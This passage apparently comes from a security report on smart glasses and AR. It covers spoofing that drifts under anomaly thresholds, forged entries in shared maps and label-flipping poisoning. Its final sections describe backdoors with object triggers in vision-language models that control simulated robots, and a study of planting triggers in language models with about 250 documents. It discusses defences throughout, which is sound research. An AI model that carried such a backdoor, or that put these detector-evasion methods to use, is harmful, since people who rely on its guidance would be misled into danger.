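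In the jogging example, false motion data that started 1.5 seconds late would fail the test, and data that started half a second late would pass. If the two false signals matched perfectly, the residual would be no larger than normal, so no threshold could distinguish the attack from normal data.

### Drifting slowly under the threshold

An attacker who controls only one sensor can still pass the test by moving the false position gradually. After each accepted reading, the tracking software moves its estimate part of the way towards the measurement. Suppose it moves a fifth of the way and the attacker always keeps the false position 10 centimetres ahead of the prediction. Each update then moves the estimate by 2 centimetres. At ten updates per second, the estimate drifts at 0.2 metres per second, or 12 metres in a minute, while *d*² never rises above 4 (ignoring noise).

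The attacker has to know roughly where the system estimates the wearer to be, which may differ from the wearer's true position. Jung and Yoon (2025), in *Neutralization of IMU-Based GPS Spoofing Detection using external IMU sensor*, solved this problem for vehicles that use satellite positioning. In their attack, a device attached to the vehicle uses its own IMU to imitate the vehicle's calculations and adjusts the false position accordingly. The vehicle's estimate also moves towards each false position it accepts, which makes the next estimate easier to predict. They report that they could inject false positions undetected. On a headset, a malicious app that reads the motion sensors could supply similar information.

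A cumulative test looks for residuals that keep pointing the same way. Random errors largely cancel when added up, but a constant offset does not. After *n* updates, a 10-centimetre offset has added up to 10*n* centimetres, while the standard error of the sum is only 5√*n*. For the sum,

*d*² = (10*n*)²/(25*n*) = 4*n*,

which passes 9.21 at the third update. The test raises the alarm after 0.3 seconds, when the estimate has moved 6 centimetres.

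A smaller offset takes longer to detect and does more damage in the meantime. With an offset of 1 centimetre, *d*² is *n*/25, so the alarm comes after 231 updates, or 23 seconds. By then the estimate has moved 46 centimetres. Sensors also have small constant errors, such as those from a slightly misaligned camera, and a sum that kept adding them indefinitely would eventually raise an alarm without an attack. Designers therefore have to tolerate some persistent offset, and an attacker can avoid detection by staying below that level.

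*Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) tested a related method on simulated drones whose satellite position drifted at 2, 5, 10 or 20 centimetres per second. The monitor smoothed the residuals over time before comparing them with a threshold. It detected all 20 attacks at each speed, though the true detection rate could be as low as 84%. It also raised a false alarm in one of ten flights without an attack, twice the intended rate of 5%. With only ten flights, the true false alarm rate could be from under 1% to about 45%.

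An independent reference is another solution, because the attacker's drift does not affect it. Suppose a phone's satellite receiver has a standard error of 5 metres per axis. It is far too coarse to detect a 10-centimetre offset, but a drift of 0.2 metres per second would exceed its 99% threshold of about 15 metres after 76 seconds. *Learning-based Detection of GPS Spoofing Attack for Quadrotors* (2025) makes a similar point about drones, which need satellite positions on long flights to correct the drift of camera-and-IMU tracking.

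Indoors, a headset could use external base stations, which the Valve Index already relies on for tracking. Many IMUs also include a magnetometer, which acts as a compass. *The Monado SLAM Dataset for Egocentric Visual-Inertial Tracking* (2025) reports that most leading tracking systems ignore this sensor, although it can improve accuracy. The magnetometer could expose a heading error of 86 degrees, but steel furniture or a magnet could disturb it.

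### The cost of false alarms

A 99% threshold flags 1% of genuine readings, which at ten updates per second means 360 false alarms an hour. Reducing this to one false alarm every ten hours would require raising the threshold in the example from 9.21 to about 25.6. The test would then accept residuals of up to 25 centimetres, and a patient attacker could move the estimate at half a metre per second.

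Requiring several flags in a row helps if the errors are independent, but real disturbances last. *SLAM Adversarial Lab* (2026) lists ordinary conditions that can degrade or stop camera tracking, including rain, low light, a dirty or cracked lens, motion blur, video compression and dropped frames. A jogger at dusk could therefore set off several flags in a row without any attack.

The harm from a false alarm depends on how the system responds. Ignoring one reading out of hundreds has almost no effect, but a reset like the HoloLens 2's can move every virtual object by several metres. An attacker who cannot get false data past such a system can still trigger the reset.

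### When two sensors are independent

Sensor fusion works best when sensors make unrelated errors. For example, a dark room blinds a camera without affecting an IMU. Security also requires that no single action by an attacker can corrupt both sensors. If an attacker has a 10% chance of deceiving each sensor and the two attempts are independent, the chance of deceiving both is 1%, but it stays at 10% if whatever deceives one also deceives the other.

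Two cameras on the same headset look at the same scene, so a bright light or a mirror may mislead both. Sound can disturb both an accelerometer and a gyroscope, which often share a chip. A camera and an IMU are a better pair for cross-checking, because an attacker would typically use light against the camera and sound against the IMU. But Huang and colleagues cite an experiment in which sound disturbed a camera's image stabiliser and caused software to misidentify objects, so sound could make both a stabilised camera and an IMU fail.

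Cross-checking can also fail when independent sensors are compared too rarely. The hand controllers of the PICO 4 Pro combine an IMU with infrared cameras, which correct the position far less often than the IMU updates it. Jiang and colleagues designed the false motion to be close to zero each time the cameras supplied a correction. The difference between the sensors therefore stayed small at every comparison, while the virtual hand moved in between. By their account, the software then gave less weight to the cameras and more to the IMU. Comparing the sensors at unpredictable times would presumably make this attack harder.

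The sensors may also share a processor and software, as in the jogging attack, where one malicious app could read both streams. *CAESAR* (2026), a mixed-reality test platform for search and rescue, disturbs the pose after the tracking software has calculated it. The camera and IMU can then agree while the headset draws the arrow in the wrong place.

### Cross-checks tested so far

Saha, Absur and Debroy (2025) came closest to testing a real headset in *Detection and Recovery of Adversarial Slow-Pose Drift in Offloaded Visual-Inertial Odometry*. They studied headsets that save battery by sending camera and IMU data to a nearby server, which calculates the pose and sends it back. Between replies, the headset updates its pose from the IMU alone. The attacker controls the server and slightly alters some of the poses it returns.

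The defence runs on the headset and compares each returned pose with the movement the headset has measured since the last pose it accepted. A neural network trained on 100 sessions without attacks learned to compress and reconstruct normal combinations of pose and movement. Falsified poses don't fit the learned pattern, so the network reconstructs them poorly, and the headset discards them. After 12 strongly abnormal poses in a row, the headset accepts one anyway, because otherwise its own IMU-based estimate would drift too far.

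The table gives the average errors in the estimated path.

| Poses falsified | Position error, no defence | Position error, with defence | Rotation error, no defence | Rotation error, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.07 cm | 0.40 cm | 0.01° | 0.05° |
| 25% | 10.3 cm | 0.39 cm | 16.4° | 0.05° |
| 50% | 13.0 cm | 1.4 cm | 33.9° | 2.2° |
| 75% | 14.3 cm | 27.8 cm | 49.5° | 23.2° |

When an attacker falsifies up to 50% of the poses, the defence removes most of the error. At 75%, it roughly halves the rotation error but nearly doubles the position error, because the headset repeatedly has to accept false poses. An attacker who falsified every pose could presumably rely on the headset having to accept them.

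Without an attack, false alarms did little harm. The network passed more than 95% of poses, and position error rose by only about 3 millimetres. When the server falsified 25% of the poses, the network passed only 44%. Saha and colleagues explain that each false pose also corrupts the local estimate used to judge the next one. The check takes about 5 milliseconds per pose on a processor slowed down to resemble a headset's.

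All of these errors come from the best of ten runs in each condition, so typical results may be worse. The tests replayed recorded data on a desktop computer instead of a headset. The server chose at random which poses to falsify, and this mix of true and false poses may produce small jumps. A smooth, uninterrupted drift could be harder to detect. The tests also did not include an attacker who knew how the defence worked.

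In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) tested an attack on vehicles that navigate by LiDAR, and a defence against it. They used a roadside laser to insert false points into the vehicle's scans, and kept the points' movement small enough that the tracking software would not discard them as errors. In a real-world test, the attack disrupted a program even though it fused LiDAR with an undisturbed IMU.

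Their defence compares the direction and speed estimated from LiDAR with those from the IMU or wheel sensors, which the laser does not affect. It detected the position errors with over 90% accuracy. When the two estimates don't match, the vehicle drops the LiDAR estimate, continues on inertial data, and restarts LiDAR tracking after the attack.

Phones already contain the sensors for a similar check. *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices* (2026) describes a method that compares a phone's IMU readings with its satellite position and looks for unusual residuals. Its developers tried it on three smartphones, but a separate computer did the processing. For headsets, Jiang and colleagues suggest training software to check that the rotation measured by the IMU matches the movement in the camera images, but they did not build it.

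A headset would have more trouble than a car continuing to work after an alarm, because it has no wheel sensors and a position based on the IMU alone can be metres off within ten seconds. A drone whose sensors disagree can hover or land, as *Banshee* suggests, but by the time a headset removes the arrow, the wearer may already be crossing the road.

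## False data written into a map that many users share

A headset cannot compare its own sensors to find an error in a map it downloads. Devices need a shared map when several people want to see the same virtual object in the same place, or when one person leaves an object for others to find later. In *That Doesn't Go There*, Slocum, Zhang and colleagues (2024) attacked three commercial mapping systems, two from Google and one owned by Meta. They placed virtual objects in locations without being there, and retrieved objects that users had left elsewhere.

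The assumed attacker is an ordinary user with an unmodified app and no special permissions. The attacker sends the company's servers a false location rather than breaking into them.

### How two devices agree on a location

Each device measures positions from wherever it started, so "2 metres ahead" refers to a different spot on each one. To share an object, the devices need a common reference point, which they can find by comparing what their cameras see. Google's system for this is called Cloud Anchors. It works in four steps, according to Google's *Cloud Anchors allow different users to share AR experiences*:

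1. The first user points the camera at the chosen spot, such as a desk, and moves around it to capture it from several angles.
2. The device uploads this data to Google's server, which builds a three-dimensional map of the visual features around the spot. The server stores a reference point, the anchor, with this map and returns an identifier.
3. The app sends the identifier to other users.
4. When another user points a camera at the desk, the server compares the features in view with the stored map. If they match, it works out the anchor's pose relative to that user's device.

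The device can then draw the object. If *R* is the anchor's rotation and *t* its position in the device's own coordinates, an object at an offset *o* from the anchor appears at

*p* = *Ro* + *t*.

Every object attached to the anchor depends on the same *R* and *t*, so a wrong match moves them all together. A false anchor also affects everyone who uses it. *CAESAR*, the search-and-rescue test platform, aligns its users' headsets with shared anchors. If one of these were false, a rescuer who checked a marker's position with a colleague would not discover the error, because both would see the marker in the same wrong place.

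The match can never be exact, because honest users stand in different spots and the light changes. Slocum and colleagues explain that the servers therefore treat small differences as noise, and that this tolerance also helps an imitation of the place to match.

### Three systems with different rules

Cloud Anchors work best in areas the size of a room. The server uses camera images and motion data, not GPS. Any user of an app built on the service can create an anchor.

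Google's Geospatial API works outdoors wherever Google has Street View images. It locates a phone by combining its GPS position with a comparison between its camera image and Street View. Only people Google trusts, such as paid contractors, can add to the Street View images, so an ordinary user cannot corrupt the map itself.

Mapillary, which Meta acquired in 2020, is a public collection of street photographs that anyone can add to. It places each sequence of photographs using the GPS positions saved in the files. Its software then matches features between photographs to reconstruct the scene in three dimensions, and recognises objects such as traffic signs and adds them to the map.

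A false write places content in a location where the attacker is not present. A false read retrieves content meant for another location, such as a virtual whiteboard that a company wants visible only in its office. The researchers tested both on Cloud Anchors, only false reads on the Geospatial API, and only false writes on Mapillary. A false read breaches confidentiality, but only a false write can mislead another wearer, because it changes what other people see.

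### A photograph instead of the place

The researchers attacked Cloud Anchors by pointing a phone at a photograph of the location displayed on a computer monitor. They ran 16 trials of each attack in each of six scenes, then 16 more with added clutter so that the photograph no longer fully matched the real scene. The table lists the number of successes without and with clutter.

| Scene | False read | False write | False write with trigger |
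|---|---|---|---|
| Office desk | 13 / 10 | 8 / 7 | 15 / 15 |
| Bedroom desk | 12 / 7 | 6 / 4 | 13 / 12 |
| Bed | 14 / 7 | 10 / 8 | 15 / 13 |
| Garden | 5 / 2 | 1 / 0 | 3 / 1 |
| Barbecue | 16 / 15 | 16 / 15 | 16 / 16 |
| Pool | 16 / 15 | 15 / 14 | 16 / 16 |
| Total (of 96) | 76 / 56 | 56 / 48 | 78 / 73 |

Without clutter, 79% of false reads and 58% of false writes succeeded. Reads were easier because the original user had recorded the real place from many angles, giving the server many views to match. An attacker making a false write has to produce those views from a single flat picture.

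The scene mattered more than the type of attack. False writes succeeded in 31 of 32 trials in the barbecue scene but in only one of 32 in the garden scene, where the software found too few flat surfaces. Honest users had the same difficulty there. With only six scenes, the averages are a poor guide to what would happen in a new place.

In the version with a trigger, the attacker adds a distinctive object to the picture and later puts the same object in the real location to make the false content appear at a chosen moment. Without clutter, this raised the success rate from 58% to 81%. The researchers report a rate of over 90%, which matches their results only if the garden is left out. The trigger alone never made the content appear in a different place. But even without the trigger, the content appeared in the right place about half the time, so the trigger does little to hide the attack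 from people who come by before the attacker places the object.

A false Cloud Anchor also reaches only some users. It appears only on devices that request its identifier, and in the tests the second user entered the attacker's session code in the same app. Someone in a different session would not see it. But an app that automatically loaded every anchor in a museum would show the false one to every visitor.

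To test the Geospatial API, the researchers placed 23 virtual objects around a campus, then tried to retrieve them from elsewhere by showing the camera photographs on a monitor and supplying a false GPS position. They counted an object as retrieved if it took fewer than three attempts. At the best distance from the monitor they retrieved all 23, which is compatible with a true success rate as low as 85%. The success rate fell considerably at greater distances, where the picture filled less of the camera's view.

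All of these attacks ran on phones. A headset using the same services would send the same kinds of data, but nobody in this study used one to attack a shared map.

### What it takes to fake a GPS position

A GPS receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of satellite signals. To make someone else's receiver calculate a false position, an attacker has to transmit imitation signals strong enough to replace the real ones.

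Slocum and colleagues used an ordinary app to give their own phone a false position for the Geospatial API, and for Mapillary they edited the positions saved in the photo files. They call both methods GPS spoofing, but neither is sensor spoofing in the strict sense, because nothing acted on the receiver. Almost anyone with a phone and a computer could do the same, and a detector for false radio signals would not detect either method.

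GPS is also too imprecise for a wrong position to be suspicious in itself. Mapillary's *Editing Uploads* (2014) explained that phone GPS is accurate to within a few metres at best and is sometimes much worse, so Mapillary let users correct the positions of uploaded photographs.

Matching features between photographs removes some of this error, but it mainly corrects the photographs' positions relative to one another. In *How does Mapillary correct GPS location*, a contributor describes photographs that lined up with one another but were in the wrong place on the map. An attacker who moves a whole sequence together produces the same pattern.

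### From two swapped positions to a "dig safe" sign

The researchers' main example is a construction site where workers wear glasses that show them where to dig. One part of the site is open grass, and a gas line runs under another part. The map should link photographs of the grass to a "dig safe" sign and photographs of the pipes to a warning.

The attacker uploads genuine photographs of both places but swaps their GPS positions. Suppose the grass is 300 metres from the gas line, and the "dig safe" sign belongs 5 metres in front of the spot where the first photograph of the grass was taken. The error reaches a worker in five steps:

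1. The worker stands near the gas line, and the glasses upload a camera image.
2. The server correctly matches the image with the attacker's photographs of the pipes.
3. Those photographs carry the position of the grass, so the server places the worker on the grass, 300 metres away.
4. The server finds the "dig safe" sign 5 metres ahead of that position and sends it to the glasses.
5. The glasses draw the sign 5 metres in front of the worker, beside the gas line.

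The researchers carried out the write attack eight times, using 15 sequences of photographs in total. Mapillary accepted all 15, which is compatible with a true acceptance rate as low as 78%. They ran the tests with Mapillary's permission in a closed area that the public could not see, so the results don't show how long a false sequence would stay on the public map.

There is less evidence about what the worker would see. Mapillary had no public app for viewing overlays, so the researchers built a simple viewer from its open-source software and demonstrated the swap on one pair of places. Their viewer located the worker from the camera image alone. A commercial product might also use the worker's GPS position, which would be 300 metres from the position on the map. Even a receiver with a standard error of 5 metres per axis would reveal that discrepancy, but it would not reveal a swap between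 two doors 8 metres apart, one labelled as an exit and the other as closed.

In a separate demonstration, the researchers edited a stop sign into photographs of an empty street. Mapillary's software recognised the sign and added it to the map, although it rejected cruder edits. The researchers published one successful example but did not report a success rate.

### An error that outlasts the attacker

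Writing false data into a shared map is data poisoning in the strict sense, because the false record stays in the map even if the attacker has left the area or was never there. The worker's camera, motion sensors and GPS receiver all work correctly, so there is no faulty sensor to find.

How long false data stays in a shared map depends on the system. Unity, which makes software for building apps that use such maps, gives Google's stored anchors a default lifetime of one day or 365 days, depending on how the app identifies itself to Google. According to Slocum and colleagues, maps that cover the whole world usually have no expiry date and last for years.

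Other services may also copy the error. Esri announced in *Introducing Mapillary Global Street-level Imagery (beta)* (2026) that Mapillary's photographs were being added to a map collection for users of its mapping software. Slocum and colleagues mention the Overture Maps Foundation, through which Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and others combine map data. Deleting the original record would not necessarily remove such copies.

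Even the original can be awkward to correct. In *How to correct misplaced objects/features in the map?*, Diego asked Mapillary to move misplaced objects, and its staff replied that they could not do this by hand. Someone had to delete the photographs or add new ones so that the software would recalculate the positions.

Google's *ARCore Cloud Anchor Management API* explains that app owners can list and delete their Cloud Anchors, but they first have to notice that one is false. Google deletes the images after it builds an anchor's map, according to UploadVR. This protects privacy, but an app owner who suspects that someone filmed a monitor has no images to check.

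### Checking that a contributor was there

Slocum and colleagues trained a neural network to detect photographs on a monitor, using colour and depth images from a HoloLens 2 recorded in 12 real places and in front of monitors showing the same places. The network had 84% precision and 80% recall when tested on three new places.

If these figures refer to detecting fakes, and the test contained as many fake images as genuine ones, the network missed 20% of the fakes and wrongly rejected about 15% of the genuine images. An attacker who made three independent attempts would have a 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, chance of getting at least one fake accepted. Wrong rejections matter little in a busy square, where another visitor will soon contribute, but a remote spot could lose its only contribution of the month.

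Many phones have no depth sensor, and Ishizue and colleagues fooled a similar check with an infrared mirror. Depth data also cannot stop the swap on Mapillary, because the photographs there are genuine.

An ordinary camera might also detect a monitor, though the researchers did not test this. When a camera moves sideways in a real room, a nearby desk shifts further in the image than the wall behind it. If the camera is filming a photograph of the room on a monitor, the desk and wall shift together. The server already uses these shifts to build its map, so it could look for places that seem too flat. It would have to make exceptions for murals and posters, but honest visitors would need no extra equipment.

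To stop the swap, a service could check that a photograph fits its stated location. Mapillary screened uploads for unsuitable content but did not make this check. In 2014, Zamir, Ardeshir and Shah developed a method for finding and correcting wrong GPS positions in large photo collections. It uses many groups of three matching photographs to estimate where a photograph was taken. Far fewer groups are available where photographs are scarce, since twenty photographs form 1,140 groups of three and three photographs form only one. In a place with few visitors, the attacker's photographs may be the first, and the check could then reject the genuine ones that follow.

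A service can also require several people to confirm a contribution. If three people visit a place each month, requiring three confirmations delays a new entry by about a month, but an attacker with three accounts could confirm a false entry immediately.

Niantic, which created Pokémon Go, lets contributors to its map judge one another's proposals for new places, and users say that fake places have already got in. In *Fake Cluster of Wayspots in Roseville, Michigan*, users complain that reviewers approved groups of fake places, some apparently with AI-generated photographs. They suspect carelessness or collusion. A user in *Notorious fake nominations with existing fake spots* reports that reviewers accepted a place although a sign in the photograph showed it was 200 kilometres away. In *Appeal removal of wayspot*, a user in South Korea writes that Niantic removed one fake place, but somebody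 had created another in the meantime. These are individual complaints about a map for phone games, so they don't show how common the problem is.

Proof of presence requires the contributor to show something available only at the location. Slocum and colleagues suggest printed QR codes that the owner of the place changes regularly, so that an old photograph no longer works. At a spot with two visitors a week, changing the code weekly requires one trip for every two visitors. Anyone who goes there can photograph the current code and pass it on. The researchers also suggest requesting images from more distances and angles, which makes a flat picture harder to use but gives honest contributors more work.

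The researchers expect that the most effective defence will be to limit who can write to the map. A service could accept contributions only from trusted people, but places that none of them visit would have an outdated map or none. A reputation system would let more people contribute, based on their past behaviour. However, it would disadvantage someone who passes through a remote village once and has no record, and a patient attacker could earn a good reputation before submitting false data. Human moderators could check entries, but they are expensive and must live close enough to visit the places in question. Another suggestion, related to signing contributions, is to accept only watermarked images that include their GPS position.

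### What Google and Meta have changed

Slocum and colleagues told Google and Meta about their findings, but their paper reports no reply or fix. A limited search found no public statement about the attacks from either company.

Google still supports Cloud Anchors. Its developer guide describes the same matching of visual features and mentions no check that the device is physically present, though Google may have added checks that it does not document. Google limits each app and IP address to 30 new anchors a minute, which hinders mass uploads but does not prevent someone from uploading a single false anchor.

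Mapillary made contributing easier in late 2025, when its iPhone app began to allow imports of photographs from other sources, according to its forum. Users can report a photograph for having an inaccurate location, as Mapillary's *How to report an image* explains. Staff deleted wrongly located photographs from one account and asked users to send them any others they found, according to *The mysterious phoneuploader?*. Users will probably report a wrong position on a busy street, but one on a rarely visited track could go unnoticed for years.

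## Poisoned training data and hidden triggers

False data in a training set can change how a model behaves for every wearer, wherever they are, while false data in a shared map misleads people only in the places it describes. But an attacker usually has less control over a training set, because the developer decides which data to use.

A limited search found no published experiment that poisoned the training data of commercial smart glasses. The evidence comes from phones worn on the body, simulated household robots, and language models that process only text.

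### How a wearer's question becomes a training example

Meta now lets wearers opt out of AI training on the images they ask Meta AI about, according to Engadget's *Meta will stop training its AI on 'visual data'*. The opt-out does not cover audio. Meta says it does not train on the photos that wearers take for themselves.

Contractors who label images for Meta draw boxes around objects so that a model can learn to recognize them, according to Help Net Security's *Workers reviewing Meta Ray-Ban footage encounter users’ intimate moments*. Much of what the public knows about this work comes from a February 2026 investigation by two Swedish newspapers, which interviewed employees of Sama, a contractor in Nairobi. The employees had seen footage showing people undressing and people's bank details. Meta ended its contract with Sama less than two months later, according to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled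 the contract*.

More than 70 people have since sued Meta, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta glasses captured and shared intimate images without users’ consent, lawsuit claims* (2026). Meta disputes the allegations, and the plaintiffs had not proven them in court when *‘Feeding the beast’* (Hong, 2026) described the case in September. In October, two US senators asked Meta to explain when contractors can see the images and when it trains models on them, according to Engadget's *Senators are looking into 'serious privacy risks' with Meta's AI glasses* (2026).

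This reporting documents a privacy problem, and none of it alleges that anyone planted false images or labels. It does show that a dishonest wearer could choose the images but not their labels, which contractors write. The opt-out protects privacy but doesn't prevent poisoning, because an attacker would leave training switched on.

A device can also adapt to its owner. Meta uses data that wearers choose to share from their glasses and wrist devices to improve its products and personalise the wearer's experience. Someone who borrowed a device that adapted to its owner might train it on habits that are not the owner's, but the damage would not spread to other people if the adaptation applied only to that owner.

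### False labels on genuine movements

Activity recognition turns motion sensor readings into labels such as "walking" or "sitting". Developers can record volunteers in a laboratory, which is safe but produces small datasets, or collect recordings from the public through an app. App contributors may supply both the readings and the labels. An attacker can therefore submit genuine readings from a walk with the label "standing", which is called a label-flipping attack.

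In *Label Flipping Data Poisoning Attack Against Wearable Human Activity Recognition System*, Shahid, Imteaj and colleagues (2022) simulated the attack on a public dataset. Its 30 volunteers, aged 19 to 48, wore a smartphone while walking on the level, climbing and descending stairs, sitting, standing and lying down. Three quarters of the volunteers supplied the training data and the rest supplied the test data. The researchers gave random wrong labels to randomly chosen training examples, then trained four kinds of classifier: a multi-layer perceptron, which is a simple neural network; a decision tree, which sorts data through a series of yes-or-no questions; and two methods that combine many such trees.

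The table shows accuracy for different shares of flipped labels. The last column shows accuracy after the researchers applied a defence to the data with 30% of labels flipped.

| Classifier | 0% | 1% | 5% | 15% | 30% | 30%, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer perceptron | 94% | 93% | 77% | 39% | 19% | 89% |
| Decision tree | 86% | 83% | 65% | 35% | 18% | 82% |
| Random forest | 92% | 92% | 84% | 56% | 27% | 88% |
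| XGBoost | 96% | 93% | 83% | 55% | 27% | 88% |

With 30% of labels flipped, the first two classifiers did little better than guessing, which would be right about 17% of the time with six equally common activities.

These losses are much larger than random flips should cause. If 30% of the labels are wrong, 70% of the walking examples are still labeled "walking", and only about 6% are labeled as each of the other five activities. A classifier that learns the most common label among similar examples would still usually be right. Even a decision tree that copied the label of a single similar example should be right about 0.86 × 0.70, or 60%, of the time, not 18%. The researchers do not explain the difference. They also write that every classifier fell to 50% or less at 15% flipped, although their results show 56% and 55% for two of them. False labels can harm a classifier, but these results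 should be independently replicated before anyone relies on the size of the losses.

The defence requires a smaller set of recordings with trusted labels, for example from sessions the developer filmed. For each new recording, the software finds the most similar trusted recordings (nine in the published results) and replaces the submitted label with the most common label among them. The replacement label was right more than 90% of the time, even when the trusted set was 5% of the training data.

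With the defence, the perceptron's accuracy fell from 94% when 1% of labels were flipped to 89% when 30% were, and the other classifiers declined similarly. If the software had replaced every submitted label, the share flipped would have made no difference. One possible explanation is that the researchers relabelled only the examples they had flipped, but a real defender would not know which those were.

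The method also disadvantages contributors who move differently from the trusted volunteers. Someone who uses a walking frame may not move like anyone in the trusted set, so the software could replace their correct label with a wrong one. Fall detection matters most to older people, but nobody in this dataset was over 48.

### Making a model fail at one thing

Shahid and colleagues tested an untargeted attack, which is meant to cause as many errors as possible. A targeted attack changes the model's response only in particular cases. As an example, they describe an attacker who makes a system classify a fall caused by a heart attack as sitting down, so that it does not call for help.

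Suppose a developer tests a fall detector on 1,000 recordings, ten of which are falls. The unpoisoned model correctly classifies all ten falls and 940 of the other 990 recordings, so its accuracy is 95%. After an untargeted attack, the model might correctly classify only seven falls and 660 other recordings, and the developer would notice that accuracy had fallen to 66.7%. A targeted attack might make the model miss nine of the ten falls but leave its other classifications unchanged. Accuracy would then be 94.1%, a drop of 0.9 percentage points.

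The targeted attack may also need fewer false labels. If the training set has 10,000 recordings and 100 of them are falls, relabelling 90 of the falls as "sitting" changes only 0.9% of the labels. A developer can catch this by measuring accuracy separately for each activity, provided the test data includes enough examples of the rare and dangerous ones.

### A household object as a trigger

A backdoor is harder to find in testing because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. In *BEAT*, Zhan, Ha and colleagues (2025) trained backdoors into vision-language models that controlled simulated household robots. The models saw the scene from a first-person camera, as with smart glasses. In one simulator, the trigger was a kitchen knife, and the model was trained to abandon its task, pick up the knife and put it on the sofa. In the other, the trigger was a vase, which the model was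 trained to drop on the floor.

The assumed attacker controls all of the model's fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples) and then publishes the model for others to download. This gives the attacker far more power than a wearer who submits misleading photographs. A small company that builds glasses around a downloaded model would be more exposed than one that trains its own.

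An object is a difficult trigger because it looks different from every angle. Zhan and colleagues first trained each model on a mixture of normal and malicious demonstrations. Malicious steps made up between 23% and 50% of the mixture for the two openly available models. This training alone was unreliable, and one model started the malicious behaviour in 81% of scenarios that contained no trigger. The researchers then trained the openly available models to respond differently to paired images of the same scene with and without the object. After this second stage, these models produced no false activations in 100 trigger-free scenarios per simulator, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.6%.

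The table compares each backdoored model with one that had only harmless fine-tuning.

| Model and trigger | Normal tasks completed, harmless training | Normal tasks completed, backdoored | Attack success with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL 7B, knife | 17% | 18% | 77.9% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B, vase | 32% | 34% | 59.2% |
| InternVL3 8B, knife | 19% | 23% | 74.1% |
| InternVL3 8B, vase | 24% | 26% | 80.8% |
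| GPT-4o, knife | 27% | 23% | 32.4% |
| GPT-4o, vase | 36% | 14% | 55.8% |

The backdoor did not reduce normal performance in Qwen2-VL or InternVL3, so a customer who compared task scores would have no reason to suspect it. But even the harmless models failed at most tasks, which makes a small loss of quality hard to detect. GPT-4o received only the first stage of training, because OpenAI's fine-tuning service did not support the second with images, and its normal performance suffered. It did not learn the backdoor until the researchers gave it extra training on the moment when the trigger appears.

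The backdoor also activated 92.3% of the time when the researchers put the knife in unusual places, such as a bathroom or a garden. But all the tests were simulations. The simulator used for the knife tests also drew boxes around objects, which made the trigger easier to recognise than in a plain photograph.

A backdoored model on glasses might describe a road as clear whenever a certain logo was in view. A filter that looks for planted instructions would miss such an attack, because the trigger need not contain any text. Nobody in this study tested anything similar.

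### What 250 documents can and cannot show

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) makes backdoors look much easier to plant. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). They added documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 such documents and failed with 100.

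Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data. The largest model in this study learned from 260 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. Controlling 0.1% of them would take about 155,000 documents of the length the researchers used, but their 250 documents made up only 0.00016%. When they fine-tuned an existing model, the attack also needed a similar number of poisoned examples whether the harmless data contained 1,000 examples or 100,000.

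If the same number applied to glasses, one wearer who asked 50 questions a day about staged scenes could produce 250 images in five days. But if the company selected only one image in 1,000 for training, the wearer would need to ask 250,000 questions.

There are also good reasons to doubt that the number applies to wearables. An object used as a trigger looks different as distance, angle and light change, unlike a phrase made of fixed characters. Souly and colleagues wrote both the trigger and the response, but a contractor, not the attacker, labels the images from glasses. Their backdoor made the model produce gibberish, which is a simpler behaviour than telling a wearer that a staircase is flat ground. The researchers say that more complex behaviours may need more data, and they did not test whether their backdoors survive the later training that makes a model helpful and safe.

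Zhan and colleagues used roughly 1,500 to 1,650 malicious steps in each simulator. They varied the ratio of malicious to harmless data but did not separate the effect of the ratio from the effect of the absolute number, so their results cannot show whether a near-constant number of malicious steps would also suffice for images.

A dishonest contractor would avoid the labelling problem. Souly and colleagues note that attackers could infiltrate the firms that supply fine-tuning data, but that few researchers have studied how feasible this is. A developer could have two contractors label each image independently and investigate disagreements, which would roughly double the labelling cost.

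### Finding a backdoor or training it away

Ordinary tests before release are unlikely to reveal a rare trigger. If the trigger appears in one scene in 10,000, a test with 1,000 random photographs has about a 90% chance of not including it.

Developers can instead search for the trigger by adding different objects to test scenes and looking for a sudden change in the model's answers. Testing 1,000 common objects one at a time might find a trigger such as a knife or a vase. But Zhan and colleagues point out that a trigger could also be a combination of objects, and 1,000 objects form 499,500 pairs. It could even be an event, such as an apple falling, which a search through still photographs would miss.

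Another approach is to examine the model's internal calculations, on the assumption that malicious actions leave a different pattern there. Zhan and colleagues tried a standard version on their own backdoor. It detected 45% of malicious actions but also flagged 35% of normal ones, only slightly better than flagging actions at random. Telling the model not to do anything harmful reduced the attack's success rate from 77.9% to 64.7%.

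Further training on harmless examples worked much better, reducing the attack's success rate to zero after a small number of steps. Souly and colleagues also found that their backdoors weakened with continued training on clean text, though slowly and at different rates. The developer doesn't need to know the trigger but needs clean data and enough computing power to fine-tune the model. Zhan and colleagues consider the cost too high for many people who download models, but a manufacturer of glasses could more easily afford it.

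Filtering and relabelling require access to the training data, which federated learning keeps on the users' devices. Each device trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only the resulting changes, which a server averages. Suppose nine uncompromised devices each send an increase of 0.1 for one of the model's numbers, and an attacker sends a decrease of 2. The average is a decrease of 0.11, so the attacker has reversed the result. Robust aggregation replaces the average with a calculation that extreme values affect less, such as the median, which in this example is still an increase of 0.1.

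An attacker can get around this protection by proposing changes of normal size, or by controlling enough devices to move the median. An honest wearer with an unusual way of walking may also send an extreme value, which the server then largely ignores. Robust aggregation would not help with the images from Meta's glasses described above, because Meta collects the images themselves.

### False memories

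An assistant with long-term memory can mislead its owner without anyone retraining the model. Most smart glasses do not have such a memory yet and work only from recent context, according to Yuan and colleagues. In a typical design, the assistant stores each image and conversation with a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When the user asks a question, the assistant retrieves the entries whose numbers are closest to the question's and bases its answer on them.

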